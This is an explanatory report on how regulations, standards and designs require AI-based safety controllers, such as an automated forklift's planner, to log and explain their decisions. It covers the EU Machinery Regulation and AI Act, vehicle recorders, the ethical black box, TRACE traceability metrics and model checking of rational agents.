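In *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025), Pierrick Balaire of the testing and certification company Intertek argues that the term covers any system whose behaviour came from adaptive learning, even if the learning stopped before sale. A frozen network is as opaque and as hard to predict as one that keeps learning, and these are the risks regulators worry about. Balaire also points out that the vast majority of deployed models are frozen, so the duty would miss nearly all the machine learning in use if the term covered only machines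 that learn during operation.

The Regulation's wording suggests that not every trained model is self-evolving. Its list of higher-risk products includes, as Baker McKenzie (2025) reports, safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If every trained model were self-evolving, the words "self-evolving behaviour" would be redundant. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation*, part of a French engineering reference work, likewise treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. Section 1.2.1 also prohibits hazardous changes to settings or rules that the machine generates, including during its "learning phase", which suggests that the legislators had in mind machines that keep learning after delivery.

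The narrow reading seems to fit the text better, but the broad one seems to fit the text's purpose better. Balaire's employer sells certification, and the broad reading would increase demand for it, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Official guidance hasn't resolved the matter. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation, and its machinery expert group endorsed the first four chapters on 5 November 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, one of them covers the tracing log, but as of October the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI-based safety functions. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding.

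Whether a safety component counts as self-evolving affects certification as well as logging. Self-evolving safety components belong to Part A of the Regulation's list, and products in Part A need certification by a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from the expert group's April meeting, confirm that this is obligatory, whereas for Part B a manufacturer can declare conformity itself if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards. A manufacturer in doubt can record the decision data for a year at modest cost, but it has no equally cheap way to hedge on certification.

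### The AI Act's logs

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a logging duty of its own for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to at least one of these purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
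- monitoring by the provider after sale;
- monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Article 12 lists specific data fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page says the law is needed partly because it is difficult to find out why an AI system took a particular action. Article 12 requires systems to log events, but not the reasons for their actions. A log that records only the time of every stop could well comply without helping the supervisor understand the planner's decisions. Article 13 adds that deployers must be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. This may require some explanation, but the article doesn't prescribe a method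 or level of detail.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to its official text on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators explained that standards and national authorities weren't ready. A product type already on sale by the new date can stay on sale without meeting the requirements until its design changes significantly.

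The Omnibus also moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's annex where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on logging (Article 12), storage of logs by the provider (Article 19), quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

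Article 26 is missing from that list. The Commission therefore has to carry over the forklift manufacturer's duty to keep logs, but not the corresponding duty of the warehouse company that uses the truck, even though that company's supervisor will be the one asking questions on the day of an accident.

### The argument over the machinery exemption

The legislators' stated reason was that the two laws overlapped, since both would have covered an AI system that detects people near a machine. They wanted a single set of rules suited to the sector, with protection consistent with the AI Act. The European Parliament's press release on the final vote, *AI Act* (2026), lists "No overlapping rules for machinery product safety" among the main results. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

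Caroli (2026) recounts in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that Parliament wanted to exempt all the regulated product sectors, arguing that a second layer of oversight would duplicate costs. Most member states disagreed until Germany won the support of France and Italy. Machinery was the only one of the twelve sectors to be exempted. Caroli objects that exempting sectors one by one risks inconsistent rules and overloads the bodies that write the standards.

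The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the change and fears that the transfer will weaken the AI Act's safeguards. Its article in Social Europe describes a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency braking fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but there is no record that the driver or a safety representative could use to find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. In the meantime, manufacturers that follow the AI Act's harmonised standards have a presumption of conformity for the AI part of a machine. The confederation replies that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

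The Machinery Regulation makes recording decision data compulsory from January 2027, eighteen months before the AI Act would have required logs for any product, and its retention period is twice as long. The complaint that machinery now has no equivalent AI-specific recording duty therefore goes too far. The unions have a better case on access, because the driver in their example couldn't demand the decision data and the employer may never have a duty to keep a log.

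They also worry that the EU will narrow the definition of a safety component. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control, but still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. That clearly covers a brake meant to detect people.

The dispute over whether a frozen network is self-evolving poses a more immediate risk. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment, and the delegated acts will cover only high-risk AI. If a frozen network is not self-evolving, and nothing else puts the forklift on the list for compulsory certification, its AI could be exempt from the one-year record, assessment by a notified body and the future logging rules. The Commission could prevent this by defining "self-evolving".

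### What the technical standards add

A company can usually choose not to follow a technical standard, but it then has to show by other means that its product is safe. The standards contain most of the engineering detail that the laws leave out.

IEC 61508 deals mainly with development traceability. Part 3 of the 2010 edition recommends software techniques according to safety integrity level. These include forward traceability, which means checking that each safety requirement is addressed in the design and the tests, and backward traceability, which means checking that each item in the design and the tests serves a real safety need. The standard recommends both at the two lower levels and highly recommends them at the two higher levels, where a developer who omits them must justify the omission.

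Under Part 1 of IEC 61508, whoever operates the equipment should also keep a chronological record that includes the time and cause of each demand on the safety system and how the system performed. On the forklift, a demand arises whenever an obstacle comes within the stopping distance. This record is closer to a history of the safety module's interventions than anything in the tracing log, but it doesn't cover the planner's choice that led to the demand.

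ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in safety functions. It is a technical report, so it is informative and sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety standards are sufficient to assess it, additional methods could fill the gap, or no adequate methods are known. It treats transparency and explainability as properties to consider in that assessment, but doesn't specify how much of either is enough. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and worked examples. As a technical specification, it can set requirements, though it ranks below a full international standard.

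IEEE 7001, the final version of the draft that Winfield and colleagues described, defines testable levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of several groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. For users, level 1 requires little more than documentation. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief, immediate explanation. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation. An assessor can check whether these functions exist and work. The standard doesn't prescribe a level for forklifts or any other product, so a manufacturer can comply with a low one. Passing the level 3 test doesn't show that the explanation is faithful.

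Aviation guidance goes further on explanation. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It separates the explanations that pilots and controllers need during operation from those that engineers, certifiers and investigators need before or after it. The detail and timing of explanations for crews have to suit the situation, since a pilot with ten seconds to react can't read a long explanation. For use after the flight, the applicant should provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain how the system behaved and interacted with its user.

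This is the clearest demand in any of these documents for a record that supports an explanation, but it is guidance and doesn't cover systems that operate without human oversight. EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. The Digital Omnibus obliges the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when making aviation rules on AI safety components.

### Recorders in automated cars

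Road vehicle regulators have been more specific about what to store. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that take over the driving in a motorway lane. Each car needs a data storage system for automated driving, which makes an entry whenever one of these things happens:

- the system switches on or off, with the means by which the driver switched it off;
- the system asks the driver to take over, with the cause;
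- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input;
- an emergency manoeuvre begins or ends;
- the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop after the driver fails to respond;
- the car detects a collision or a severe failure.

Each entry has a date and a time to the second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. The record is mainly meant to establish whether the person or the system was driving, so it includes reasons for handovers but not for driving decisions. An investigator can learn that the car began an emergency manoeuvre at 14:03:27, but not which other manoeuvres the system evaluated or how it classified the object ahead. A separate event data recorder, under UN Regulation No. 160, stores physical quantities such as speed and braking for the seconds around a crash.

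China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a record of the identity of the vehicle and its software, the vehicle's motion, the automated system's operating state, the driving environment, and the actions of the people on board. Some events need only a timestamped entry, while a collision requires data over a period of time. The environmental data can help an investigator distinguish a car that failed to detect a pedestrian from one that detected the pedestrian and drove on. The standard doesn't require a record of the options the planner rejected.

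Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the choice of what data vehicles must record to regulations. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose review led to the Act, recommended in 2022 that cars record the time and location of each detected collision and each activation or deactivation of the self-driving system. They wanted companies to keep the data for 39 months, because an injured person normally has three years to bring a claim. They also wanted companies to share the data with insurers who need it to settle claims. Officials have left explainability out of the draft safety principles, so any duty to explain a decision will have to come from later rules.

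### Who must record what

In the table, "not fixed" means that the rule or proposal sets no single period.

| Rule and status | Who has the duty | What to record | For how long | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, tracing log (from 20 January 2027) | Machine manufacturer | Changes to safety software and data; versions uploaded | 5 years after upload | National authorities, on reasoned request |
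| Machinery Regulation, decision data (from 20 January 2027, "self-evolving" machines only) | Machine manufacturer | Safety-related decision-making of software-based safety systems | 1 year after collection | National authorities, on reasoned request |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (from 2 August 2028 for AI in products other than machinery) | Provider and deployer | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | At least 6 months | Provider, deployer and authorities |
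| Delegated acts for AI in machinery (due to apply by 2 August 2028) | Machine manufacturer | Must reflect Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
| IEC 61508 (voluntary standard) | Developer; operator | Links from requirements to design and tests; demands on the safety system | Not fixed | Assessors and maintainers |
| EASA guidance (2024) | Applicant for approval | Data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight | Not fixed | Investigators and engineers |
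| UN Regulation No. 157 (in force) | Carmaker | Activations, handovers, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, failures | Depends on storage capacity | Whoever national law admits |
| GB 44497-2024, China (in force) | Carmaker | System events, vehicle motion, surroundings, occupants' actions | Depends on storage capacity | Whoever national law admits |
| Law Commissions' proposal, Britain (2022) | Company responsible for the self-driving system | Time and location of activations, deactivations and collisions | 39 months | Insurers, to settle claims |

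## Specifying the decision record

The laws and standards leave most of the content of a decision record to the manufacturer, who therefore has to write a requirement that a tester can judge as met or not met. Such a requirement is hard to write. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, sets out approval requirements for automated shuttles and similar vehicles, developed in a French research project. Its logging requirement is that each AI component must be able to log its outputs against its inputs and keep the log for a period that depends on how critical the function is. The paper leaves open how often to record, how long to keep the data, whether every component has to log, and whether it has to log all the time. Until these questions are settled, two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same forklift.

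### From questions to fields

The questions an investigator will ask are a useful starting point for specifying the record. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Arnold and Perren, 2022) lists what an investigator needs to know, in work for Britain's Department for Transport. The list includes whether the automated system was on, which subsystems were active and working, and whether the vehicle was inside the conditions it was designed for. It also includes the position and heading of every object the system detected, so that the investigator can compare them with CCTV, witness accounts and marks at the scene. That comparison can expose a perception fault only if the record includes the system's own estimate of the scene.

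The list has more to do with what the vehicle perceived than with how it chose. An assessor of action selection also has to ask what else the controller could have done, how close the choice was, whether anything overruled it, and whether the machine then obeyed. Together the questions lead to ten fields, shown here with made-up values for the forklift's stop beside the rack:

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the stop |
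|---|---|---|
| Time and cycle number | When was this, and is a record missing? | 14:03:27.150, cycle 1,204,883 |
| Versions of software, model and settings | What was running? | Planner checksum; safety module 2.3; margin 0.3 m |
| Inputs, or a reference to them | What did the sensors deliver? | Scanner frame 88,412; camera frame 35,365 |
| Scene estimate | What did the controller take to be there? | Object at 1.4 m, probability of a person 0.08 |
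| Options considered | What else could it have done? | Carry on at 2 m/s; slow to 1 m/s; stop |
| Scores | How close was the choice? | 0.81; 0.64; 0.22 |
| Option chosen | What did the planner propose? | Carry on at 2 m/s |
| Verdict of each checking layer | Did anything overrule the proposal? | Rule layer: passed; safety module: replaced |
| Command sent | What did the brakes receive? | Controlled stop |
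| Motion achieved | Did the truck obey? | 2.0 m/s now, 0 m/s 22 cycles later |

The supervisor can learn more from the scene estimate than from the stored inputs and outputs. A probability of 0.08 means the planner failed to recognise the worker. If it were 0.93, the planner would have recognised the worker and still ranked continuing first, which is a different fault and needs a different repair. The record still doesn't show why the network produced 0.08.

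Record fields proposed for other systems overlap heavily with these. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls for sensor recordings, lossless if possible, along with the behaviour state, parameters and controller variables over time. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) describes a tracing framework that also captures how the robot interpreted its perceptions and verified its steps. For software agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping the complete inputs to the model and a separate activity log for each component, so that investigators can work out what each component contributed.

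The options and scores need the most care in a learned controller. Some planners generate a set of candidate motions and score each one, so the software only has to save the list. Others map the camera image directly to a single motion. These have no rejected options, so the field should read "none generated"; a list made afterwards would misrepresent how the action was chosen. If the planner samples its action from the policy $\pi(a|s)$, the record needs the probabilities and the random number used in the draw. Without that number, an engineer can't tell whether a replay selected a different action because of a fault or because of a different random draw.

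### Writing it so that it can fail

With the fields settled, the forklift's requirement might read as follows:

- In every planning cycle while the drive motor has power, the controller shall write one record containing all ten fields.
- In any hour, no more than 1 record in 10,000 may be missing, and never two in a row.
- The clocks of the scanner, cameras, planner, safety module and brakes shall agree to within 5 milliseconds.
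- Recording shall add no more than 1 millisecond to the longest planning cycle.
- An outside engineer shall be able to read the records using only the software and documentation supplied with the truck.

The numbers are illustrative, but they follow largely from the truck's speed. At 2 metres a second, the truck covers 10 centimetres in one 50-millisecond cycle, which is the difference between the 1.4 metres it had and the 1.5 metres it needed. If the scanner's clock were off by one cycle, an investigator who matched entries by time would pair the stop with a reading of 1.3 metres and conclude that the safety module had braked late, or with a reading of 1.5 metres and conclude that it had braked for no reason.

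The last line of the requirement comes from experience with cars. Event data recorders store data in manufacturers' own formats, which investigators need special equipment to translate. Arnold and Perren estimated in 2022 that investigators could get data from only 15–20% of the vehicles on British roads, and they want automated vehicles to use a standard format.

The record also has to connect with the development trace. For the hazard "truck strikes a person", the links might look like this:

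| Requirement | Component | Record fields | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop short of any obstacle | Scanner and safety module | Scanner reference, verdict, command, motion | Drive at a dummy at full speed on dry and wet floors |
| Slow down when people are near | Planner | Camera reference, scene estimate, options, scores, choice | Move a half-hidden dummy into the aisle, in several sets of clothes |
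| Give way to people | Rule layer | Scene estimate, choice, verdict | Feed in a simulated report of a person |
| Carry out a stop order | Brakes | Time, command, motion | Order a stop with a full load |

Each test checks that the truck behaves correctly and that the record agrees with an independent measurement, such as footage from a high-speed camera beside the track. The table also helps check the specification. If a requirement has no record fields next to it, nobody will be able to investigate a breach of it. A field that doesn't appear in any hazard's rows probably doesn't need to be in the record, unless it applies to every hazard, as the version numbers do.

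### What the storage allows

A record of about 2 kilobytes is enough for the forklift. Twenty detected objects at 50 bytes each take up half of it, ten options with scores take up another 400 bytes, and the times, versions, references, verdicts and commands fill most of the rest. A truck running continuously at 20 decisions a second would record 40 kilobytes a second, or about 3.5 gigabytes a day. A year of records would take up 1.3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

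If the cameras and scanner together produce 100 megabytes of raw sensor data a second, a day's worth is 8.6 terabytes, 2,500 times as much as the decision records. Most manufacturers will therefore want to write decision records continuously and keep raw data only from around events of interest.

Recorders usually do this with a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new data overwrites the oldest. One minute of the forklift's sensor data takes up 6 gigabytes. When a trigger fires, the recorder might, for example, copy the 30 seconds before it and the 10 seconds after it to permanent storage, which takes 4 gigabytes. Ten triggers a day come to 40 gigabytes, about half a percent of the full stream.

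Outside those captures, however, the decision record refers to camera frames that no longer exist. An investigator can read that the planner reported no person but can't check the image or replay the decision. Storing a 50-kilobyte compressed image every second would add 4.3 gigabytes a day. These images would often show whether somebody was in the aisle, but they couldn't replace the planner's original input in a replay.

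Everything then depends on the trigger rules. Chapman (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a companion report to Arnold and Perren's, divides them into two families. Lagging measures respond to harm that has already happened, such as an airbag firing or a sudden change in the vehicle's kinetic energy. They rarely give false alarms, but they miss many minor collisions and say little about risks that haven't yet led to one. Leading measures respond to signs of danger, such as a short time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed:

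$$TTC = \frac{d}{v}$$

When the forklift braked, the time to collision was $1.4/2 = 0.7$ seconds. No lagging trigger would have fired, because the truck hit nothing. A leading trigger set at one second would have saved the images of the worker, but it would also fire whenever the truck drove quickly towards a rack before turning, using up disk space on images of shelving. Chapman recommends using leading and lagging triggers together.

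A trigger can also miss the same events as the system it monitors. If the recorder saves images only when the planner reports a person nearby, it will discard the cases in which the planner overlooked one. The forklift's triggers should therefore include every intervention by the safety module and every case in which the scanner detects an object that the planner has not reported. A few captures at random times each day would give engineers some chance of finding problems that none of the triggers cover.

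Even so, some events will come to light late. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for safety engineers, warns in its guidance on autonomous systems that nobody may notice that a system has caused an accident or near miss if the system itself is undamaged. By the time a worker mentions at the end of a shift that a truck came too close, the ring buffer will have overwritten the images. A button that lets staff save the last minute of images would help, as would a way to suspend deletion once someone opens an investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends the latter for agents, with developers keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs further study. The default can't be shorter than any legal retention period.

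### The ethical black box

The best-known published design for such a recorder began as a 2017 proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka. They argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, and called it the ethical black box because they considered it unethical for a robot not to have one.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle et al., 2020) sets out what a data recorder should store for a social robot, one that works among untrained people. The list includes sampled sensor data, motor commands and the resulting joint positions, speech, battery level, network status, the robot's location and its high-level decisions. The recorder would overwrite its oldest data, as other recorders do. A flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and a car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds.

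A fictional accident illustrates why a decision record should include the health of each sensor. An elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen, and her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. Investigators extract 24 hours of data and find no entry for the fall. That gap alone could mean that the robot detected nothing or that the recorder had failed. But the data also include faulty sensor readings, repeated loss of the connection to the home's central hub, and the robot's spoken requests for help with that connection. An interview with the cleaner suggests that regular wiping with disinfectant caused the sensor fault. Recording sensor health helps investigators distinguish "no person detected" from "detector not working", though a fictional case can't show that the recorder works.

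Two years later, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presented a first draft of an open standard with three types of record. One metadata record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. An index record gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are robot data records, each with a date, a time and a checksum for detecting accidental damage. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't disturb the robot's operation.

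Decisions have their own field, which holds a four-digit code followed by an optional reason. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left and the field contains the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected". The same record lists eight infrared readings. Six are 0.05, and the other two, from neighbouring sensors, are 0.23 and 0.15. A reader can check the stated reason against these readings, which would not be possible with only a message on a screen.

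However, the draft has serious gaps as a specification for the forklift. It has no field for rejected options or their scores. In the robot data records, every operational field is optional, including the decision, so a log containing only times and checksums could conform. The robot's version number is also optional, and because the recorder holds only one metadata record, a software update halfway through the log could go unrecorded. A manufacturer can put the missing items into a spare field, but then an outside investigator needs the manufacturer's key to read them.

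The suggested recording intervals are also far too long for a forklift. The draft proposes a default of one record every 2 seconds for motors and short-range sensors, and one camera image every 10 seconds. The forklift makes 40 decisions in 2 seconds and stops in 1.1 seconds, so the entire stop could fall between two records. The default intervals may be adequate for a slow-moving companion robot, and the draft allows different ones.

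### Measuring how much can be traced

An assessor needs a way to judge how complete a decision record is. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes TRACE, a framework that stores the rejected alternatives that the ethical black box leaves out. The paper also defines accompanying measures of completeness.

TRACE divides a robot's decision-making into four layers. The perception layer lists the detected objects, with links to the sensor data behind each one. The belief layer draws inferences such as "aisle blocked" and stores which observations led to them. The action layer saves the chosen command, the alternatives, the rationale and the conditions that would have changed the choice. The final layer compares the intended motion with the actual one and writes the record. In one example, a worker stands 1.5 metres away and the robot stops, recording a collision risk of 0.70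 as the reason. It also records that it would have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2.

The main measure is evidence traceability. For a decision $d$ with a set of contributing factors $F_d$, it is the fraction of factors that a documented chain links to an item of sensor evidence $e$ in the evidence set $E$:

$$ET(d) = \frac{|\{f \in F_d : f \text{ has a documented link to some } e \in E\}|}{|F_d|}$$

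Suppose the forklift's decision rests on four factors: the distance ahead, the probability of a person, the truck's speed and the weight of its load. If the record links the first three to sensor readings but not the weight, the score is 0.75. A companion measure gives credit for incomplete chains:

$$ET_{\text{partial}}(d) = \frac{1}{|F_d|}\sum_{f \in F_d} \frac{\text{depth}(f)}{\text{max depth}}$$

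If the record documents two of the three steps behind the weight and lacks only the original sensor reading, the partial score is $(1 + 1 + 1 + \tfrac{2}{3})/4 \approx 0.92$.

Temporal continuity measures gaps in the log between times $t_1$ and $t_2$:

$$TC = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \text{gap}_i}{t_2 - t_1}$$

Decision reconstructability is 1 if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale, and 0 if any of them is missing:

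$$DR(d) = \mathbf{1}[\text{action} \in \text{log}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{alternatives} \in \text{log}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{rationale} \in \text{log}]$$

Temel tested the framework on a simulated robot that made ten decisions a second in a warehouse of 50 by 30 metres. The test covered five scenarios of 100 decisions each: a clear path, a pedestrian crossing at medium distance, a pedestrian closer than 2 metres, several pedestrians at once, and a forklift on a collision course. The simulation deliberately introduced faults. The camera was unavailable 12% of the time and the laser scanner 2% of the time. In addition, 3% of evidence links were corrupted, 2% of causal links failed to save, 2% of rationales were cut short, and 2.5% of the searches for alternative conditions ran out of time.

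The reported averages are 98.6% for evidence traceability, 99.0% for temporal continuity and 98.1% for reconstructability. Evidence traceability was lowest on the clear path, at 96.4%, and reached 100% with the approaching forklift. Recording took 0.12 milliseconds per decision.

The 98.1% figure conflicts with the paper's own count of 23 decisions out of 500 that were not fully reconstructable, which gives 95.4%. The lower figure is also what we would expect from the simulation's settings, since cut-off rationales and timeouts together affect about 4.5% of decisions. To that extent, the result repeats the fault rates that Temel chose. The paper also compares TRACE with three methods of explaining a network's outputs, which score 20–35% on evidence traceability, but Temel estimated those scores from the methods' design without running the methods.

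The measures are more useful than the results. A manufacturer could write "evidence traceability of at least 99% in every test scenario" into a specification, and a program could check it from the logs. But an average doesn't show where the gaps fall. A 50-second test with 99% continuity is missing half a second of records, which is harmless if scattered over quiet driving but serious if it coincides with the braking. The forklift's requirement therefore forbids two missing records in a row.

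The formula's other weakness is that it counts documented links, whether or not they are accurate, and only for factors that the log lists. If the planner had learned to slow down for yellow vests, the log could still list "person ahead" as the factor, with a link to a camera frame, and score 100%. High evidence traceability therefore shows only that the listed factors have documented links. Separate tests are needed to check whether the record reflects the factors that actually led to the action.

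TRACE also requires the planner to expose its detected objects, beliefs and candidate actions, which a network that maps images directly to motion doesn't do. Temel acknowledges that real hardware may behave differently from the simulation and that nobody has yet checked whether investigators find the reconstructions useful.

Storage is calculated in much the same way as for the forklift, at 2–5 kilobytes per decision. Temel estimates that six months of records for 100,000 robots would take up more than 30 petabytes, and suggests keeping full detail for only 24 hours. After that, flagged decisions would stay complete and routine ones would be reduced to summaries. If a worker reported a near miss two days later, only a summary would remain unless it had been flagged at the time.

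### Common faults and their signs

Some faults in a decision record are easy to spot in a sample of real logs, before anyone needs them for an investigation.

If the system doesn't store rejected options, every record contains a single option or always gives the winner a score of 1. Reviewers then can't tell a clear preference from a near tie that a small change in the input might have reversed. The planner may also discard some motions before scoring them. If it discarded "slow down" at that stage, retraining the scoring component won't help, so the record should also list the discarded motions and the reason for dropping them.

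When clocks disagree, a log can show effects before their causes, such as a brake command with an earlier time than the verdict that triggered it. The sample log in Winfield and colleagues' draft standard contains an example, presumably by mistake. A "Run" command timed at 08:40:27 sits between entries for 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, and has the same time as the "Halt" command that precedes it in the log. A reader couldn't work out from the times alone how long the robot had stood still. The draft standard records the robot's clock time alongside the recorder's, which exposes a steady difference between them. A running cycle number preserves the order of events even when the clocks are wrong.

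The version field in a decision record may be empty, or may not change on the day of a known update. This often happens when the software copies a label from a settings file that somebody forgot to edit. It is safer if the truck computes a checksum of the loaded network weights each time it starts. The settings need a checksum too, because changing the safety margin from 0.3 metres to 0.2 alters the truck's behaviour without changing the code.

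**Logging can slow the control loop.** The signs are longer planning cycles with the recorder on, or missing records in crowded aisles, where there are the most objects to record and a delay is most dangerous. The controller should hand each record to a separate process and continue without waiting for the disk. If the disk is full, the recorder should drop records and count them, without affecting braking. Temel's 0.12 milliseconds is encouraging but comes from a simulation, so testers need to measure the longest cycle on the truck's own computer, with the busiest scene they can stage and a nearly full disk.

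A log may contain personal data, such as faces, voices or drivers' names, that nobody can link to any of the assessor's questions. Warehouse records can also show who took long breaks or worked slowly, so staff may distrust the system and employers may be tempted to misuse it. Blurring faces only partly solves this, because a planner replayed on blurred images doesn't receive its original input. It is better to keep original images only for triggered events, restrict them to investigators, and blur the copies used in reports.

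## Choosing a controller whose choices can be read

A decision record can hold only what the controller produces. If the forklift's planner is a single network that turns camera images into motions, it produces no options, scores or reasons, so a better recorder doesn't help. The manufacturer can instead choose a selection mechanism that engineers can read. It can write the high-level choices as explicit rules about goals and beliefs, or arrange the truck's behaviours in a tree by priority. If it already has a well-trained network, it can replace the network with a decision tree or a short program that behaves much like it.

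### A rational agent above the controls

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) divides the controller into two parts. Conventional control software keeps the speed steady and carries out manoeuvres. A program above it, called a rational agent, chooses which manoeuvre to carry out.

The agent works with three kinds of stored data. A belief is an entry such as "person near", which may be false. A goal is a situation for the agent to bring about, such as "pallet at the dock". An intention is a goal that the agent is already pursuing. The programmer also writes a set of plans, each with a trigger, a guard (the conditions that must hold) and a body (the steps to take). Two of the forklift's plans might be:

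| Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
| New goal: "pallet at the dock" | Has the belief "route planned" but not "person near" | Drive at 2 m/s |
| New goal: "pallet at the dock" | Has the beliefs "route planned" and "person near" | Slow to 1 m/s |

To trace a choice, an investigator looks up the program's beliefs and goals at that moment and the plan whose guard they satisfied. These are the real reasons for the choice, because the program uses nothing else to make it.

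Sensors deliver numbers, so another component has to turn them into beliefs. Dennis and colleagues built one for a satellite. It derives beliefs such as "thruster broken" from readings such as fuel pressure. On the forklift, this component would compare the network's probability of a person with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a probability of 0.08 would not produce the belief "person near".

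Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends a similar division for safety-critical systems. High-level decisions should follow explicit rules, because engineers can verify and explain them. Neural networks should handle tasks that nobody knows how to write as rules, such as recognising objects in an image. The drawback is that engineers have to write down the agent's knowledge by hand, and some problems are hard to express as logical statements.

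### Checking every choice the agent can make

A test runs a program on one set of inputs. A model checker explores every path the program can take and compares each with a property written in logic. Dennis and colleagues use one that works on the agent's actual code, not a simplified copy. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Engineers list every belief that the sensors could add or remove.
2. Whenever the agent asks for its current beliefs, the checker saves the state of the program, supplies one combination of beliefs and lets the program continue.
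3. Once it has followed that path to the end, the checker returns to the saved state and supplies the next combination.
4. If no path violates the property, the checker has proved it. Otherwise it reports a path that does.

With $n$ independent yes-or-no beliefs, there are $2^n$ combinations to try at each such point. Four beliefs give 16, and twenty give about a million.

One of the published cases is a cruise control that must keep a safe distance from the car in front. The agent's goal is to drive at the speed limit. It accelerates towards that speed only if it has the belief "safe" and the driver isn't pressing either pedal. If the driver presses the accelerator, the car speeds up only if "safe" is among the agent's beliefs, and if that belief disappears, the car brakes. The property to prove was

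$$\Box\,(\mathbf{A}_{\text{car}}\,\text{accelerate} \rightarrow \mathbf{B}_{\text{car}}\,\text{safe})$$

Here $\Box$ means "at all times", $\mathbf{A}$ marks the agent's latest action and $\mathbf{B}$ marks a belief. The formula means that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes the car is a safe distance from the one in front. The checker proved this for every combination of the four incoming beliefs, including the case in which the driver is braking and accelerating at once, which a faulty sensor could report. For a version that changes lanes, the checker proved that the agent moves left or right only if it believes the move is safe.

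Model checking can also find faults that tests have missed. Dennis and colleagues had already tested their satellite agent on physical equipment and in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures. The checker then found cases that the agent's plans didn't handle. In one, a thruster broke after the agent had aborted the manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired reported a fault again. The programmers added plans for both. Similar coincidences could easily happen with a forklift, such as a person appearing just as the truck cancels its route, and testers are unlikely to think of them all.

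The checks can be slow, however. With no thruster failures, the satellite check covered 33 states and took 10 seconds on a laptop. When any of three thrusters could fail, a check covered 16,609 states and took 79 minutes. The researchers also wanted to prove that the satellite would recover from a failure and still reach its position, but the full problem was too large, so they proved this only with one thruster allowed to fail.

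### What the proof leaves out

The cruise-control property contains "believes safe" rather than the "is safe" a passenger would want, because proving that nothing bad ever happens would require an accurate model of the road, the tyres and the other drivers. Dennis and colleagues therefore prove only that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe.

Suppose the manufacturer has proved that the forklift's agent never drives at full speed while it has the belief "person near". When the half-hidden worker stepped into the aisle, the recognition network reported a probability of only 0.08, so the agent didn't have that belief. It kept driving towards the worker, and this was consistent with the proof.

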